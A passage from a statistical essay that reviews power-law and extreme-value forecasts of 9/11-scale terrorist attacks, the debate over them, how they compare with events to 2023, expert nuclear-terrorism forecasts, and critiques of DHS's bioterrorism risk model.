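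3. They choose x_min. For each candidate value, they fit the curve and measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. They keep the value with the smallest gap. In the real data this is 10, which leaves 994 attacks in the tail.
4. They find the α that makes the observed death tolls most probable. If deaths could take any value, the formula would be α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min), where n is the number of attacks in the tail and x_i is the toll of each. Because deaths are whole numbers, they solve a discrete version by computer. The result is 2.4, give or take 0.1.
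5. They calculate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. If F is the fitted probability that a tail attack stays below that size, the chance is 1 − F^(n+1). The extra one makes up for the attack they removed.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 10,000 times and average the results.

They also tried a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and a stretched exponential, in which the density at a death toll of x is proportional to x^(β−1) exp(−λx^β), with β below 1. Both eventually fall faster than any power law, but they can look very similar to one over the range of the data.

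| Curve | Chance per deadly attack | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, x_min fixed at 10 | 0.0000270 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, x_min chosen afresh each time | 0.0000346 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential, x_min fixed at 10 | 0.0000157 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, x_min fixed at 10 | 0.0000090 | 11% | 6–17% |

The top row is easy to check. Multiplying 13,274 attacks by 0.000027 gives 0.358 expected attacks, and 1 − exp(−0.358) is 30%.

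Clauset and Woodard had defined a statistically unlikely event as one with a probability below 1%. They concluded that 9/11 was not an outlier, since all four estimates are far above that threshold. The conclusion follows for these curves, but the data could not show which curve was right, because neither alternative fitted significantly better or worse than the power law. The chance per attack differs by a factor of three between the log-normal and the simpler power law. The 2007 study had rejected the log-normal, using a different test on about a third fewer attacks.

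JASON had already made a simpler version of the calculation. It read a power law off a graph in the 2007 study, which gave a 0.0000282 chance that any one deadly attack would be at least as large as 9/11. Over the study's 9,101 deadly attacks, that implies a 23% chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack between 1968 and 2006. JASON also made a rough check using the fitted line, which predicts that the deadliest of 9,101 attacks would kill about 1,100 people. The attack on New York killed 2.5 times as many. On the same line, attacks at least that deadly are 28% as common as attacks that kill at least 1,100 people, so 9/11 was surprising, but not extraordinarily so.

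Clauset and Woodard thought that JASON had used a slightly wrong constant. They recalculated the probability with a power law that started at one death and got 18%, but under this version only 4.0% of deadly attacks would kill ten or more people, when the true share was 7.5%. Starting the curve at ten deaths gave 32%. JASON's constant gives an impossible result at the lower end, a 157% chance that a deadly attack kills at least one person. It works well for very large attacks, where its probability per attack is almost the same as the 0.0000288 behind the 32% estimate.

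The difference between 23% and 32% therefore comes almost entirely from the number of attacks. Clauset and Woodard's data run about eighteen months longer than JASON's, to the end of 2007, and contain 46% more deadly attacks. Many of the additional attacks were in Iraq. Because the method treats every attack as a draw from the same worldwide distribution, it has the strange result that small attacks in Baghdad in 2007 make an attack on New York in 2001 look less surprising.

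### How much the estimate changes with the data

Clauset and Woodard call their result highly robust, and it is in the sense that most of their checks also gave probabilities well above 1%. But the estimated probability varied a good deal from check to check.

Clauset and Woodard also analysed 38,255 deadly attacks in the Global Terrorism Database and estimated a 53% chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 over 38 years, with a 90% interval of 12–85%. The best-fitting power law had an exponent (α) of 2.91 and began at 39 deaths. It fitted rather poorly, which they attributed to the many death tolls that sources had rounded to 10, 20 or 100. Fitting a separate curve to each type of weapon in the RAND-MIPT data raised the overall estimate for that dataset to 56%. For attacks in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, the estimate was 3% when the minimum death toll for the curve was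 chosen by algorithm and 22.5% when it was fixed at 10.

Clauset and Woodard also made an estimate from the attacks before 1998, when the database covered mainly international ones. Although there were only about 1,600 of these, the estimated chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack was 47.5%, higher than the 35% for the full list, which includes them. The two figures cannot both be right, because the chance of at least one such attack of any kind cannot be lower than the chance of one that is international. Clauset and Woodard point out that the uncertainty intervals of the two estimates overlap, and suggest that domestic attacks have a lighter tail, meaning that a smaller share of them are very large. If so, a single curve fitted to all attacks combines two different risks. The estimated chance that any given attack is as large as 9/11 is roughly twelve times as high for the international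 attacks as for the full list.

### When the average is infinite

The value of α also determines whether the mean death toll is finite. The mean of a power law is the sum of each toll multiplied by its probability. If α is 2 or less, the probabilities of very large tolls fall too slowly for this sum to converge, so the mean is infinite. The variance, which measures the spread around the mean, depends on the square of the toll and is infinite if α is 3 or less.

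Clauset and Woodard state that the variance is infinite when α is below 2. This is true, but the variance is also infinite for some higher values of α, including the main fit's 2.4, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the main fit has a finite variance. Reich and Porter give the equivalent conditions correctly for a related curve. The mistake does not affect Clauset and Woodard's estimates, because their method never uses the variance.

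With an α of 2.4 and a threshold of 10, the median attack in the tail kills about 16 people and the mean is 35. Fewer than one in 2,500 of these attacks would be as large as 9/11, yet attacks that large or larger would account for about 11% of all deaths in the tail. An insurer who averaged losses over a few quiet decades would probably miss these deaths entirely. Attacks at least as large as 9/11 would kill about 9,600 people on average, 3.5 times the number who died in New York.

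For international attacks, the fitted α is 1.93, so the curve has no finite average death toll. The average would tend to rise as the record grew longer, without ever settling on a value. Real death tolls do have a limit, so the average depends on where one sets it. With the discrete curve that Clauset and Woodard fitted, a limit of 10,000 deaths gives a mean of about 8, and a limit of a million gives about 14. The limit thus affects the average more than anything in the data does, and the data don't show where it lies. The standard error on this α is 0.04, so a value slightly above 2, and therefore a finite mean, remains possible.

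### The forecast for 2012–2021

For their forecast, Clauset and Woodard put 9/11 back into the data and assumed that 8.3% of future deadly attacks would kill at least ten people, the same share as in 1998–2007. They then calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths under three assumptions about how many attacks would occur.

| Curve | About 400 deadly attacks a year | About 2,000 a year | About 10,000 a year |
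|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 11.7% | 46.1% | 94.4% |
| Stretched exponential | 7.2% | 30.6% | 82.3% |
| Log-normal | 4.3% | 19.3% | 64.3% |

They describe these probabilities as comparable to the historical level, although the historical figure covers forty years and the forecast covers only ten. A 30% chance over forty years is a hazard of about 0.9% a year, while the middle forecast's 46% chance over ten years is about 6% a year, roughly seven times as high. Even the optimistic scenario, with 400 attacks a year, implies a hazard about 40% above the historical rate.

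Nearly all of this increase comes from assuming 2,000 attacks a year, compared with an average of 332 over the forty years. That assumption would be reasonable if each additional attack had the same small chance of becoming another 9/11. But in Clauset and Woodard's own results, domestic attacks seem less likely than international ones to be very large. If international attacks account for most of the risk, thousands of extra bombings inside Iraq would add little to it, and the middle forecast is too high.

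### Disputes over the curve and the threshold

The journal that published the study printed six comments on it. In *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) wrote that the commentators questioned the use of death tolls to measure an attack's impact, the quality of the data, the modeling of rare events, and the treatment of attacks as independent draws from one distribution. The choice of model led to the largest disagreements about the numbers.

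Reich and Porter fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for floods and other extreme events. Under this distribution, an attack larger than a threshold μ has probability (1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) of exceeding size y. The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ sets how heavy its tail is. A power law is the special case in which σ equals μ times ξ. At every threshold they tried, Reich and Porter found more support for the generalized Pareto distribution than for the power law. They too left out 9/11.

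With a threshold of ten deaths, they estimated an 8.9% chance of a 9/11-sized attack in 13,274 attacks. The estimate fell to 1% with a threshold of 50 and almost zero with a threshold of 100. The shape parameter fell from 0.56 to 0.34 and then to −0.03, and a negative value means that death tolls have an upper limit. To choose between thresholds, they plotted the average number of deaths above each threshold among the attacks that exceeded it. This plot should form a straight line once the threshold is high enough, and it showed that ten was too low and 100 was clearly sufficient. They therefore concluded that 9/11 probably was an outlier, contrary to Clauset and Woodard. However, they did not call the original analysis inappropriate, and they noted that the power-law estimates were much less sensitive to the threshold.

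Their estimate of nearly zero rests on only 33 attacks, and the interval for the shape parameter runs from −0.45 to 0.25, which includes both bounded and heavy tails. Leaving out 9/11 also matters much more in a small sample. If attacks followed a power law, removing the largest of 34 would typically raise the estimate of α − 1 by about 10%, making the tail look lighter, while removing the largest of 995 would raise it by less than 1%. The deadliest attacks seem to give some evidence of a lighter tail than the power law implies, but too little to justify a probability of zero. Huerta, Patel and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories have also fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to casualties in the Global Terrorism Database for a single region and period, and assessed the fit.

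Mohler found a weakness in how Clauset and Woodard chose the threshold x_min. Their method minimises the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves, but that gap is always small in the extreme tail. The 40 deadliest attacks make up only 4% of the 994 in the tail, so a curve could fit all of them badly and still show a gap of only about 0.04. The method can therefore select a threshold that suits medium-sized attacks, although the aim is to estimate the largest.

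He tested this on attacks with explosives, which have the highest estimated chance of any weapon type, at 37%. When he let the power law become steeper above 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4%. The evidence for this bend is moderate. A statistical test supported it at the 7% level, but he had chosen 80 by looking at the graph, which makes such a test overstate the evidence. He acknowledged that the 43 attacks above that point might be too few.

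Mohler also asked whether the power law's predictions are physically plausible. With an α of 2.4 and 994 attacks in the tail, there is a 5% chance that the deadliest attack kills more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance that it kills more than about 37,000. If nobody could kill that many people with knives or guns, the probability of larger attacks with those weapons must at some point fall faster than a power law predicts. Schoenberg suggested a distribution that does this, the tapered Pareto, which some seismologists prefer for earthquakes. He did not fit it to terrorist attacks, but thought it might show that 9/11 was an outlier after all.

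The intervals in the original study may also be too narrow. Clauset and Woodard tested their method on artificial data and usually came within a few per cent of the true probability, but those data followed a power law, so the test did not show how well the method works when a power law is the wrong curve. In another of the comments, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) generated 1,000 sets of artificial data from each of three models and checked how often the 90% intervals contained the true probability, both with a fixed x_min and with an estimated one. In four of the six cases, the intervals contained it about as often as they should. In one case, with generalized Pareto data, they contained it only 71% of the time, and the method tended to make the tail too heavy. In the other, with data that followed a power law only above ten deaths, they contained it only 64% of the time, but this figure may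 exaggerate the problem because each set had only about 75 attacks in the tail instead of 994.

In their rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard argued that the power law deserved some priority because it was the only tail model with published mechanisms to explain how often large terrorist attacks occur. They also warned that flexible curves can fit noise, especially when a higher threshold, x_min, leaves fewer attacks to fit. Raising x_min changes the sample as well as the model, and they said that modern statistics offers no clear way to compare models fitted to samples of different sizes. They added that their framework does not require attacks to be independent and could include correlations if researchers understood them better.

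The warning about flexible curves is sound and applies to Reich and Porter's highest threshold and to Mohler's bend. The argument from mechanism is weaker. The toy model assumes that a plot's potential toll keeps growing at a constant rate, but its inventors accepted that the choice of weapon or target would impose a limit. The disagreement with Mohler and Schoenberg is about where that limit begins to matter, and the mechanism does not show where that is.

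### Whether a good fit shows a stable process

Clauset and Woodard found that the 994 attacks in the tail could plausibly have come from a power law. Their test gave a p-value of 0.40, meaning that chance alone would often produce deviations from a power law as large as those in the data. They wrote that this result "gives us license" to treat the attacks as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Forecasting requires this assumption because the curve is useful only if future attacks follow it too.

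Schoenberg objected that a good fit does not show that the distribution of attack sizes stayed the same over time. The test uses only the attacks' sizes, not their dates, so the p-value would still be 0.40 if the deadliest of the 994 attacks had all come in the last five years of the data.

When Clauset, Young and Gleditsch fitted a power law to successive two-year periods, the exponent α stayed near 2 for the first thirty years, then moved to about 2.5 after 1998, when domestic attacks entered the database in large numbers. An α of 2 implies that one in 275 attacks with at least ten deaths would reach the size of 9/11, compared with about one in 4,600 for an α of 2.5. The change in the database's coverage probably caused the shift, and terrorism itself may not have changed. The pooled data still passed the test of fit to a power law, even though the relative frequency of very large attacks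 in the data had fallen by a factor of about seventeen.

The similar overall probability from the data before 1998 offers limited reassurance, because it results from two large differences that nearly cancel out. The earlier list has about an eighth as many attacks, but each has roughly twelve times the chance of reaching the size of 9/11. A stable process would have given a similar chance per attack.

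Other patterns also suggest that attacks do not follow a single fixed process. The estimated x_min was 9 or 10 in about half of the resampled lists, but 4 or 5 in 15% of them, with a heavier tail. Gill suspected that this reflected two or more eras of terrorism, while Clauset and Woodard thought that it might come from combining different types of local attack. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found that the typical size of attacks rose and fell over a cycle of about 13 years, which they could not explain. But they saw no lasting trend in typical size over 38 years, which is probably the strongest evidence for stability in either study. However, the forecasts depend on the largest attacks, which this evidence does not cover.

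Clauset and Woodard wrote that it would be "foolish" to expect the assumption that past patterns will continue to hold strictly, or over extremely long periods. If the rate of large attacks fell faster than the rate of small ones, they noted, their method would overestimate the danger. They also urged "strong caution" in assuming that future attackers would use the same mix of weapons. The 2007 study had warned that policies aimed at the causes of terrorism might break the pattern altogether.

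### A model in which the risk changes

Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, expected the distribution of large attacks to change over time because terrorists adapt. They collected 25,594 incidents from the same database, for January 1968 to January 2006, and took the deadliest day in each half-year. They then fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, which the largest values in big samples tend towards under fairly general conditions. Its location, scale and shape parameters can each change over time.

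The number of deaths on the deadliest day grew by an average of 6.8% a year, doubling about every ten and a half years. A model with constant parameters fitted badly, and one with a trend did clearly better in a statistical test. The trend remained when the analysis was limited to international attacks, so the change in coverage in 1998 cannot fully explain it. The data also showed a break around 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution and the siege of the Grand Mosque in Mecca, a smaller one around 1991, and another in 1998. The siege was the first attack in the data to kill more than 100 people. Five more did so in the 1980s, 11 in the 1990s and 17 from 2000 to 2006.

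These results may be consistent with a fixed distribution of attack sizes, because the deadliest of many attacks is usually worse than the deadliest of a few. With an α of 2.4, a twentyfold rise in the number of attacks would make the largest about 8.5 times as deadly, even if the distribution stayed the same. Mohtadi and Murshid's trend may therefore reflect more frequent attacks, deadlier attacks or both. A change in the shape of the curve would be better evidence that attacks had become deadlier. Mohtadi and Murshid found such a change around 1979, but it was weaker when they left out 9/11.

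Allowing the risk to change made the estimates less certain. Across Mohtadi and Murshid's models, the chance of a day with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from 0 to 24% a year, and the chance of a day with at least 10,000 from 0 to 6%. Clauset and Woodard's power law with 2,000 attacks a year implies about a 23% chance each year of an attack with at least 1,000 deaths, close to the top of the range. Much of the spread in Mohtadi and Murshid's estimates came from whether they used the death tolls themselves or the logarithms of the tolls. Most of the models that used the tolls themselves had a tail so heavy that the mean was infinite, while those that used logarithms implied a maximum possible toll. They thought the truth probably lay in between.

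Mohtadi and Murshid also made separate estimates for different regions. In Western Europe, where separatist and left-wing terrorism had declined, the death toll with a 1% chance of occurring each year was between 166 and 467, depending on the model. They regarded this as a lower bound because the threat from al-Qaeda was not yet an established pattern in the European data. They could not fit a model for North America because there were few recorded attacks and most had killed nobody. They concluded that an analyst with only the American record before 2001 could not have predicted an attack on the scale of 9/11.

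## How past forecasts compare with what happened

No attack in the main databases killed as many as 2,749 people during the ten years that Clauset and Woodard forecast, which ended in December 2021. Under their middle scenario, the chance of at least one such attack was between 19% and 46%, depending on which of three curves they used, so all three implied that there would probably be none. Judging the forecast more fully requires knowing how many attacks there were, because the forecast depended on that number, and how often attacks somewhat smaller than 9/11 occurred.

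### Which scenario came closest

RAND closed its database before the forecast period began, so the count here comes from another source. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2024* (2024) reports about 30,000 deadly attacks in TerrorismTracker from 2007 to 2023, or roughly 1,765 a year. This is close to the 2,000 a year in the middle scenario.

The GTD suggests a higher number. Yearly totals in Sizzltek's *Number of terrorist incidents by country*, a copy of a Wikipedia list based on the GTD, add up to about 95,000 attacks for 2012–2019, including nonfatal ones. In the GTD data that Clauset and Woodard used as a cross-check, 39% of attacks were deadly. If the same share applied to 2012–2019, there were about 4,600 deadly attacks a year, more than twice the middle scenario but less than half the pessimistic one. The yearly number of attacks also changed greatly over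 the period, from about 17,000 in 2014 to nearly 8,500 in 2019, according to Maryland Today's *START Report Global Terrorist Violence Continues Fall* (2020). *Evolution of Global Terrorism* reports that fatal attacks in 2014 were at their highest since 1970.

The table applies the chance per attack implied by the original forecast to each of these counts.

| Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
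|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (middle scenario) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 1,765 (TerrorismTracker) | 42% | 28% | 17% |
| 4,600 (estimate from the GTD) | 76% | 57% | 39% |

The bottom row probably overstates the risk because it combines a chance per attack from RAND's data with an attack count from the GTD, which includes more small attacks. The curve fitted to the GTD itself gives about 60% for the same number of attacks. The TerrorismTracker row is the better guide, but the GTD can't be dismissed, because the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2015* (2015) found that yearly deaths in the RAND and GTD data rose and fell together from 1998 to 2008.

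Clauset and Woodard's forecast assumed that 8.3% of deadly attacks would kill at least ten people, and this assumption held up well. In TerrorismTracker's data for 2007 to 2023, slightly more than half of all attacks killed someone and slightly more than 4% killed at least ten people, so about 8% of deadly attacks killed at least ten. The share was close to the one assumed even though the centre of terrorism moved from Iraq and Afghanistan to the Sahel over those years.

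### Camp Speicher and Sinjar

Two massacres by Islamic State in Iraq in 2014 come closest to the threshold. In June its fighters seized air force cadets from Camp Speicher, near Tikrit, and executed them over four days. Iraq Body Count's *625-1566 air force cadets executed by ISIS near Saddam's former palace* treats the killings as one incident. The range is wide because workers were still exhuming bodies in 2015. The upper figure is 57% of the New York toll.

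Some official lists left Speicher out. The top entry in the Institute for Economics & Peace's list of the fifty deadliest attacks of 2014, which is drawn from the GTD, is Islamic State's attack on a prison at Badush, which killed 670 people. The US State Department also called the prison attack the deadliest since 9/11, according to CTV News' *Global terrorist attacks rose 35 per cent in 2014*, so it cannot have accepted the higher figures for Speicher. The two massacres began two days apart, during the same offensive. An analyst who merged them and used the highest toll would get 2,236 deaths, which is still too few.

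The Sinjar killings are harder to classify because they can be counted as one attack or several. In August 2014 Islamic State attacked the Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq. The same list has two entries for Sinjar on 3 August, with 500 and 67 deaths, and one for the village of Kojo on 15 August, with 80. These entries total 647 deaths, but the whole campaign killed more, with estimates in the thousands. Anyone who counts the campaign as one attack could reasonably conclude that the forecast event happened.

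Counting the whole campaign at Sinjar as a single attack would be the wrong way to score Clauset and Woodard's forecast, because they built it from individual incidents. If campaigns counted as single attacks, the historical record would also have to include the Rwandan massacres of 1994 as one event. A forecast from that record would have given a much higher probability of a very large attack, and a campaign like the one at Sinjar would have been less surprising.

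### What ten quiet years reveal

Under the middle scenario, the chance of no 9/11-sized attack in the decade was 81% with the log-normal curve and 54% with the power law. No such attack occurred, which favours the log-normal by 1.5 to 1. Someone who thought the two curves equally plausible in 2012 should now give the log-normal a 60% chance of being the better model, only slightly more than the original 50%. With the higher GTD count, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1.

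The absence of such an attack also does little to support people who had been certain that none would occur. They gave that outcome a probability of 100%, only 1.9 times the power law's. If attacks continued at 2,000 a year, it would take about 74 years without a 9/11-sized attack to favour the log-normal over the power law by 20 to 1.

### Less extreme attacks as a test

A lower threshold gives the curves more chances to fail. On the power law, attacks with at least 1,000 deaths are about four times as common as attacks with at least 2,749. The middle scenario implies 2.6 of them in ten years, or 2.3 at TerrorismTracker's rate. The log-normal implies roughly half as many, about 1.2. (This is an interpolation between its forecast for 9/11-sized attacks and the historical share with more than 100 deaths.)

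TerrorismTracker lists no attack with more than 1,000 deaths in 2012–2021. The chance of that was about 10% under the power law and 30% under the log-normal, a ratio of nearly 3 to 1 in favor of the log-normal. But if the Speicher massacre killed at least 1,000 cadets and counts as terrorism, there was one such attack, and the ratio drops to 1.5 to 1.

There have been enough attacks with more than 100 deaths for a firmer comparison. The State Department counted two in 2013, according to CTV News. START's *Country Reports on Terrorism*, which summarises data the centre compiled for the State Department under stricter rules than the GTD's, gives 20 for 2014, 14 for 2015, and 10 each for 2016 and 2017. The five-year total is 56, while the power law would predict about 33, assuming 2,000 deadly attacks a year.

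There were many more attacks with hundreds of deaths than the middle scenario implied, but none on the scale of 9/11. Extending the power law upward from those 56 attacks gives an expected 2.3 attacks with at least 1,000 deaths in those five years, and a 42% chance of at least one as deadly as 9/11. This calculation avoids the dispute over how many small attacks to count. The results suggest that the power law somewhat overestimates how often the deadliest attacks occur, as Mohler and Schoenberg suspected, but chance could easily produce one or no attacks with at least 1,000 deaths.

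The yearly figures fit a constant hazard much less well. If the average had been 11 attacks a year throughout, a year with two or fewer would have occurred about once in a thousand years. Two organisations accounted for most of the jump from two to 20. In the Institute for Economics & Peace's list for 2014, Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, carried out ten of the 20 attacks with more than 100 deaths, and Islamic State carried out six. A database that ended in 2007 could not have shown how large either group would become. The forecast of the total was roughly right because it assumed a high level of violence worldwide, but it did not predict where that violence would occur.

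### The attack of 7 October 2023

Less than two years after the forecast period ended, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Institute for Economics & Peace calls the attack the largest single terrorist attack since 9/11. It killed less than half as many people as the attack on New York, so it would not have met the forecast's threshold even if it had happened earlier. It would, however, have changed the result of the test that used a threshold of 1,000 deaths.

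The power law predicts 3.8 attacks with at least 1,000 deaths over the full 17 years TerrorismTracker covered by the end of 2023. TerrorismTracker records one. Under the power law, the chance of one or fewer was about 10%. Including the Camp Speicher massacre brings the count to two, and the chance of two or fewer was about 26%.

The Institute argues that such attacks are somewhat predictable worldwide. It reports that data from 1970 to 2011 imply an attack with more than 1,000 deaths about every 22 years, "almost exactly the gap between 9/11 and the October 7th attacks". The average may be sound, but its match with that gap is a coincidence. If attacks came at random with an average wait of 22 years, half the waits would be shorter than about 15 years and one in ten would be longer than 50. The match also disappears if the Speicher massacre counts, since it came less than 13 years after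 9/11.

The middle scenario implies an attack of this size about every four years, far more often than the 22-year figure does. Between 9/11 and the end of 2023 there were one or two, depending on whether Speicher is counted, so the 22-year figure was closer. One would expect this if the extra bombings in civil wars added little to the risk of an enormous attack, as the lighter tail of domestic attacks suggested.

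Israel's record alone offered almost no basis for expecting the attack of 7 October 2023. No attack there between 1970 and 2022 had killed more than 100 people, and the Institute describes 7 October as a black swan at the national level. In September 2023, an Israeli official and an insurer with a worldwide portfolio could have used the same database, reached very different views of how surprising a death toll above 1,000 would be, and both been right, because the official would be assessing the risk in Israel and the insurer the risk worldwide.

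### Forecasts by judgement

The best-known forecasts of catastrophic terrorism relied on judgements about motives, weapons and security. Most were about nuclear terrorism, which had no past attacks to count.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote in a 2004 book that without significant new preventive action, terrorists were "more likely than not" to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within a decade. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) recalled betting colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before 31 December 2014. He lost but stood by his estimate, and put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher.

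Three other forecasts followed within a few years of the book. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of more than 80 specialists, who gave an average probability of 29% and a median of 20% for a nuclear attack by a government or terrorists somewhere in the world within ten years. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told a congressional committee that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. He excluded dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *World at Risk*, the 2008 report of a commission set up by Congress, concluded that without urgent international action, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013.

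| Forecast | Event and deadline | Probability given | Chance this left for no such event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Terrorist nuclear explosion anywhere by the end of 2014 | 51% | 49% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere within ten years | 29% (average), 20% (median) | 71%, 80% |
| Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear explosion in a US or European city, no end date | 20% a year | 11% over ten years, 1.4% over nineteen |
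| US commission, 2008 | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction anywhere by the end of 2013 | More than 50% | Less than 50% |
| Allison, 2018 | Terrorist nuclear explosion anywhere by the end of 2024 | 51% or more | 49% or less |

No terrorist had set off a nuclear weapon when *Nuclear Terrorism* (Melley, 2017) reviewed the threat, and none has since. The periods covered by the four nuclear forecasts therefore all passed without such an attack. The commission's forecast is harder to judge because it set no minimum number of casualties, so a generous reader could count a small incident with a chemical or a toxin. Nothing like the mass-casualty attack that the commission warned of happened by its deadline.

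### Why a non-event does not refute a forecast

Allison defended his estimate by comparing it to one toss of a coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time. Such a coin lands tails 49% of the time, so he is right that a single tail is almost no evidence about the weighting. The two decades without an attack had a 24% chance on his estimate, and it would take five for the chance to fall below 5%. But comparing his estimate with a rival forecast is informative sooner. A forecast of 1% per decade would have given those two decades a 98% chance, about four times as high as Allison's.

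Allison could also defend his 2004 forecast on the grounds that it applied only if governments took no significant new action, and they did act. The United States and its partners removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries and shut down or converted more than 50 civilian research reactors. But in 2018 Allison weighed these measures against North Korea's growing arsenal and the collapse of cooperation with Russia, and concluded that the risk was still slightly better than even. If the measures did not lower the overall risk, they cannot explain why the forecast missed. He conceded that on this subject he "may have slipped from analysis to advocacy".

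Garwin's forecast of 20% a year has fared worst, because a probability that high accumulates quickly. Nineteen years without an explosion are nearly 60 times as likely if the risk is a steady 1% a year as if it is 20%. Garwin may have meant the figure only for conditions in 2007, and over ten years the ratio is only 8 to 1, but the years without an explosion are still substantial evidence against a risk that high.

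Twenty years without a nuclear terrorist attack can't settle how low the hazard is. Expert estimates of the annual probability have ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. If the probability were above one in two, the chance of twenty attack-free years would be less than one in a million. At 1% a year the chance would be 82%, and at one in three billion an attack-free record would be practically certain. The record therefore rules out the highest estimates but barely distinguishes 1% a year from almost zero. So Jenkins and Lauder (2016), in *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat*, could look at the same history and disagree about whether the threat was overblown, as Jenkins found, or growing, as Lauder did.

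### What a set of forecasts can show

With enough forecasts, one can check calibration, meaning whether events given a 50% chance happen about half the time. Twenty independent events with a 50% chance each would all fail to happen only about once in a million trials, so a forecaster with that record would be badly calibrated. One cannot multiply the nuclear forecasts' chances of being wrong in the same way, because the forecasts overlap. The absence of a nuclear attack from 2008 to 2013 is a single piece of evidence against the forecasts by Allison, Garwin, the commission and Lugar's specialists.

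The forecasts that missed were all too high, which suggests a shared tendency to overestimate. The forecasters read much of the same intelligence after the same shock. Alarming forecasts also attract more attention than reassuring ones, so a list of famous forecasts will include too many overestimates. A fair test would need every forecast that experts made, including those that drew little attention.

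A simple count of past attacks sometimes predicts better than the mood of the time. Allison wrote that soon after 9/11, anyone betting on sixteen years without an attack killing more than 100 people in the United States could have got odds of 1,000 to 1. From 1970 to 2001 the country had two such attacks, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and 9/11, a rate of one every sixteen years. At that rate, the Poisson formula gives a 37% chance of no such attack in the next sixteen years. Allison's odds are a recollection of the mood, not a recorded bet, but a forecaster who knew only the dates of those two attacks would have been far less surprised that no others followed in that period.

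### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasting tournaments usually rank people with a numerical score, such as the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. For the quiet decade after 2012, the power law's 46% scores 0.21, the log-normal's 19% scores 0.04, and a forecast of zero scores 0. Even if 46% had been exactly right, the forecast of zero would have won in 54 decades out of 100. The better forecaster would reliably come out ahead only over many decades.

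The problem gets worse as events get rarer. When no attack occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% have Brier scores only 0.0001 apart, although the first probability is a hundred times the second. A logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises overconfidence more heavily, but it too separates the two forecasts clearly only if an attack occurs.

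The same difficulty arises in a forecasting contest on deaths in armed conflict, a category much broader than terrorism. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) evaluated simple benchmark forecasts on data for 2018–2023. One set of forecasts covered monthly deaths in small map cells, where 99.5% of the historical values were zero. A benchmark that always predicted zero deaths scored almost the same as one that used the worldwide record back to the late 1990s.

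The benchmarks differed more for whole countries. The strongest used each country's last twelve months as the range of possible outcomes for the next month, and it beat the long worldwide record on every measure. So where violence is frequent, recent local frequencies predict better than a large pool of distant cases. But the method can miss mass-casualty attacks, because the previous twelve months may include nothing similar, as was true for Israel before October 2023.

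## How attackers' responses to defences change the frequencies

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a computer model that ranked 28 disease agents by the danger they would pose in terrorists' hands. Terrorists had used such agents too rarely for a count of past attacks to be much help, so DHS asked specialists to estimate the probabilities. It then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the model. In 2008 the Council's committee advised against basing any decision on the model until DHS had corrected its faults. The dispute that followed was about whether anyone can give a fixed probability to the choices of people who watch the defender and adjust. It matters well beyond bioterrorism because a rate counted from past attacks is also a fixed probability of this kind.

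### DHS's event tree and its critics

DHS took its method, the event tree, from nuclear reactor safety. The tree starts with one event and branches at every later step, and each branch has a probability that depends on the branches before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a complete path, or scenario, gives the chance of that scenario, and multiplying that by the expected deaths gives its share of the risk. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the tree has 17 stages, which cover the attackers' choices, their preparations and the points at which the authorities might stop them. The first three stages, with four attack frequencies, eight kinds of target and 28 agents, produce 896 paths. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands.

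The tree treated a terrorist's decision as a random event, like the failure of a valve. Specialists estimated the probability of each choice, and the computer picked among the choices at random according to those probabilities. The committee thought the analysis should produce these probabilities instead of taking them as inputs. The National Research Council called the model's probabilities "retrospective, whereas the terrorist is prospective". If researchers found that one agent was far deadlier than believed, the model would raise the expected deaths from an attack with that agent but leave the chance of terrorists choosing it unchanged.

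The committee also rejected the model's assumption that attacks are attempted at a constant rate, the same Poisson assumption that underlies most historical rates. It expected the United States to change its defences after any attack, as it had after 9/11, and every probability in the tree to change with them. After any detected attack, even a failed one, the old rate would be useless and analysts would have to estimate it again. This argument is too strong for a worldwide count of bombings, where one more attack changes very little, but it is much more plausible for a type of attack that has happened once or never.

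Some of the criticism was about arithmetic. If a group that has carried out one attack keeps attacking until someone stops it, and has a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten attacks. According to the committee, DHS's formula gave 1.25.

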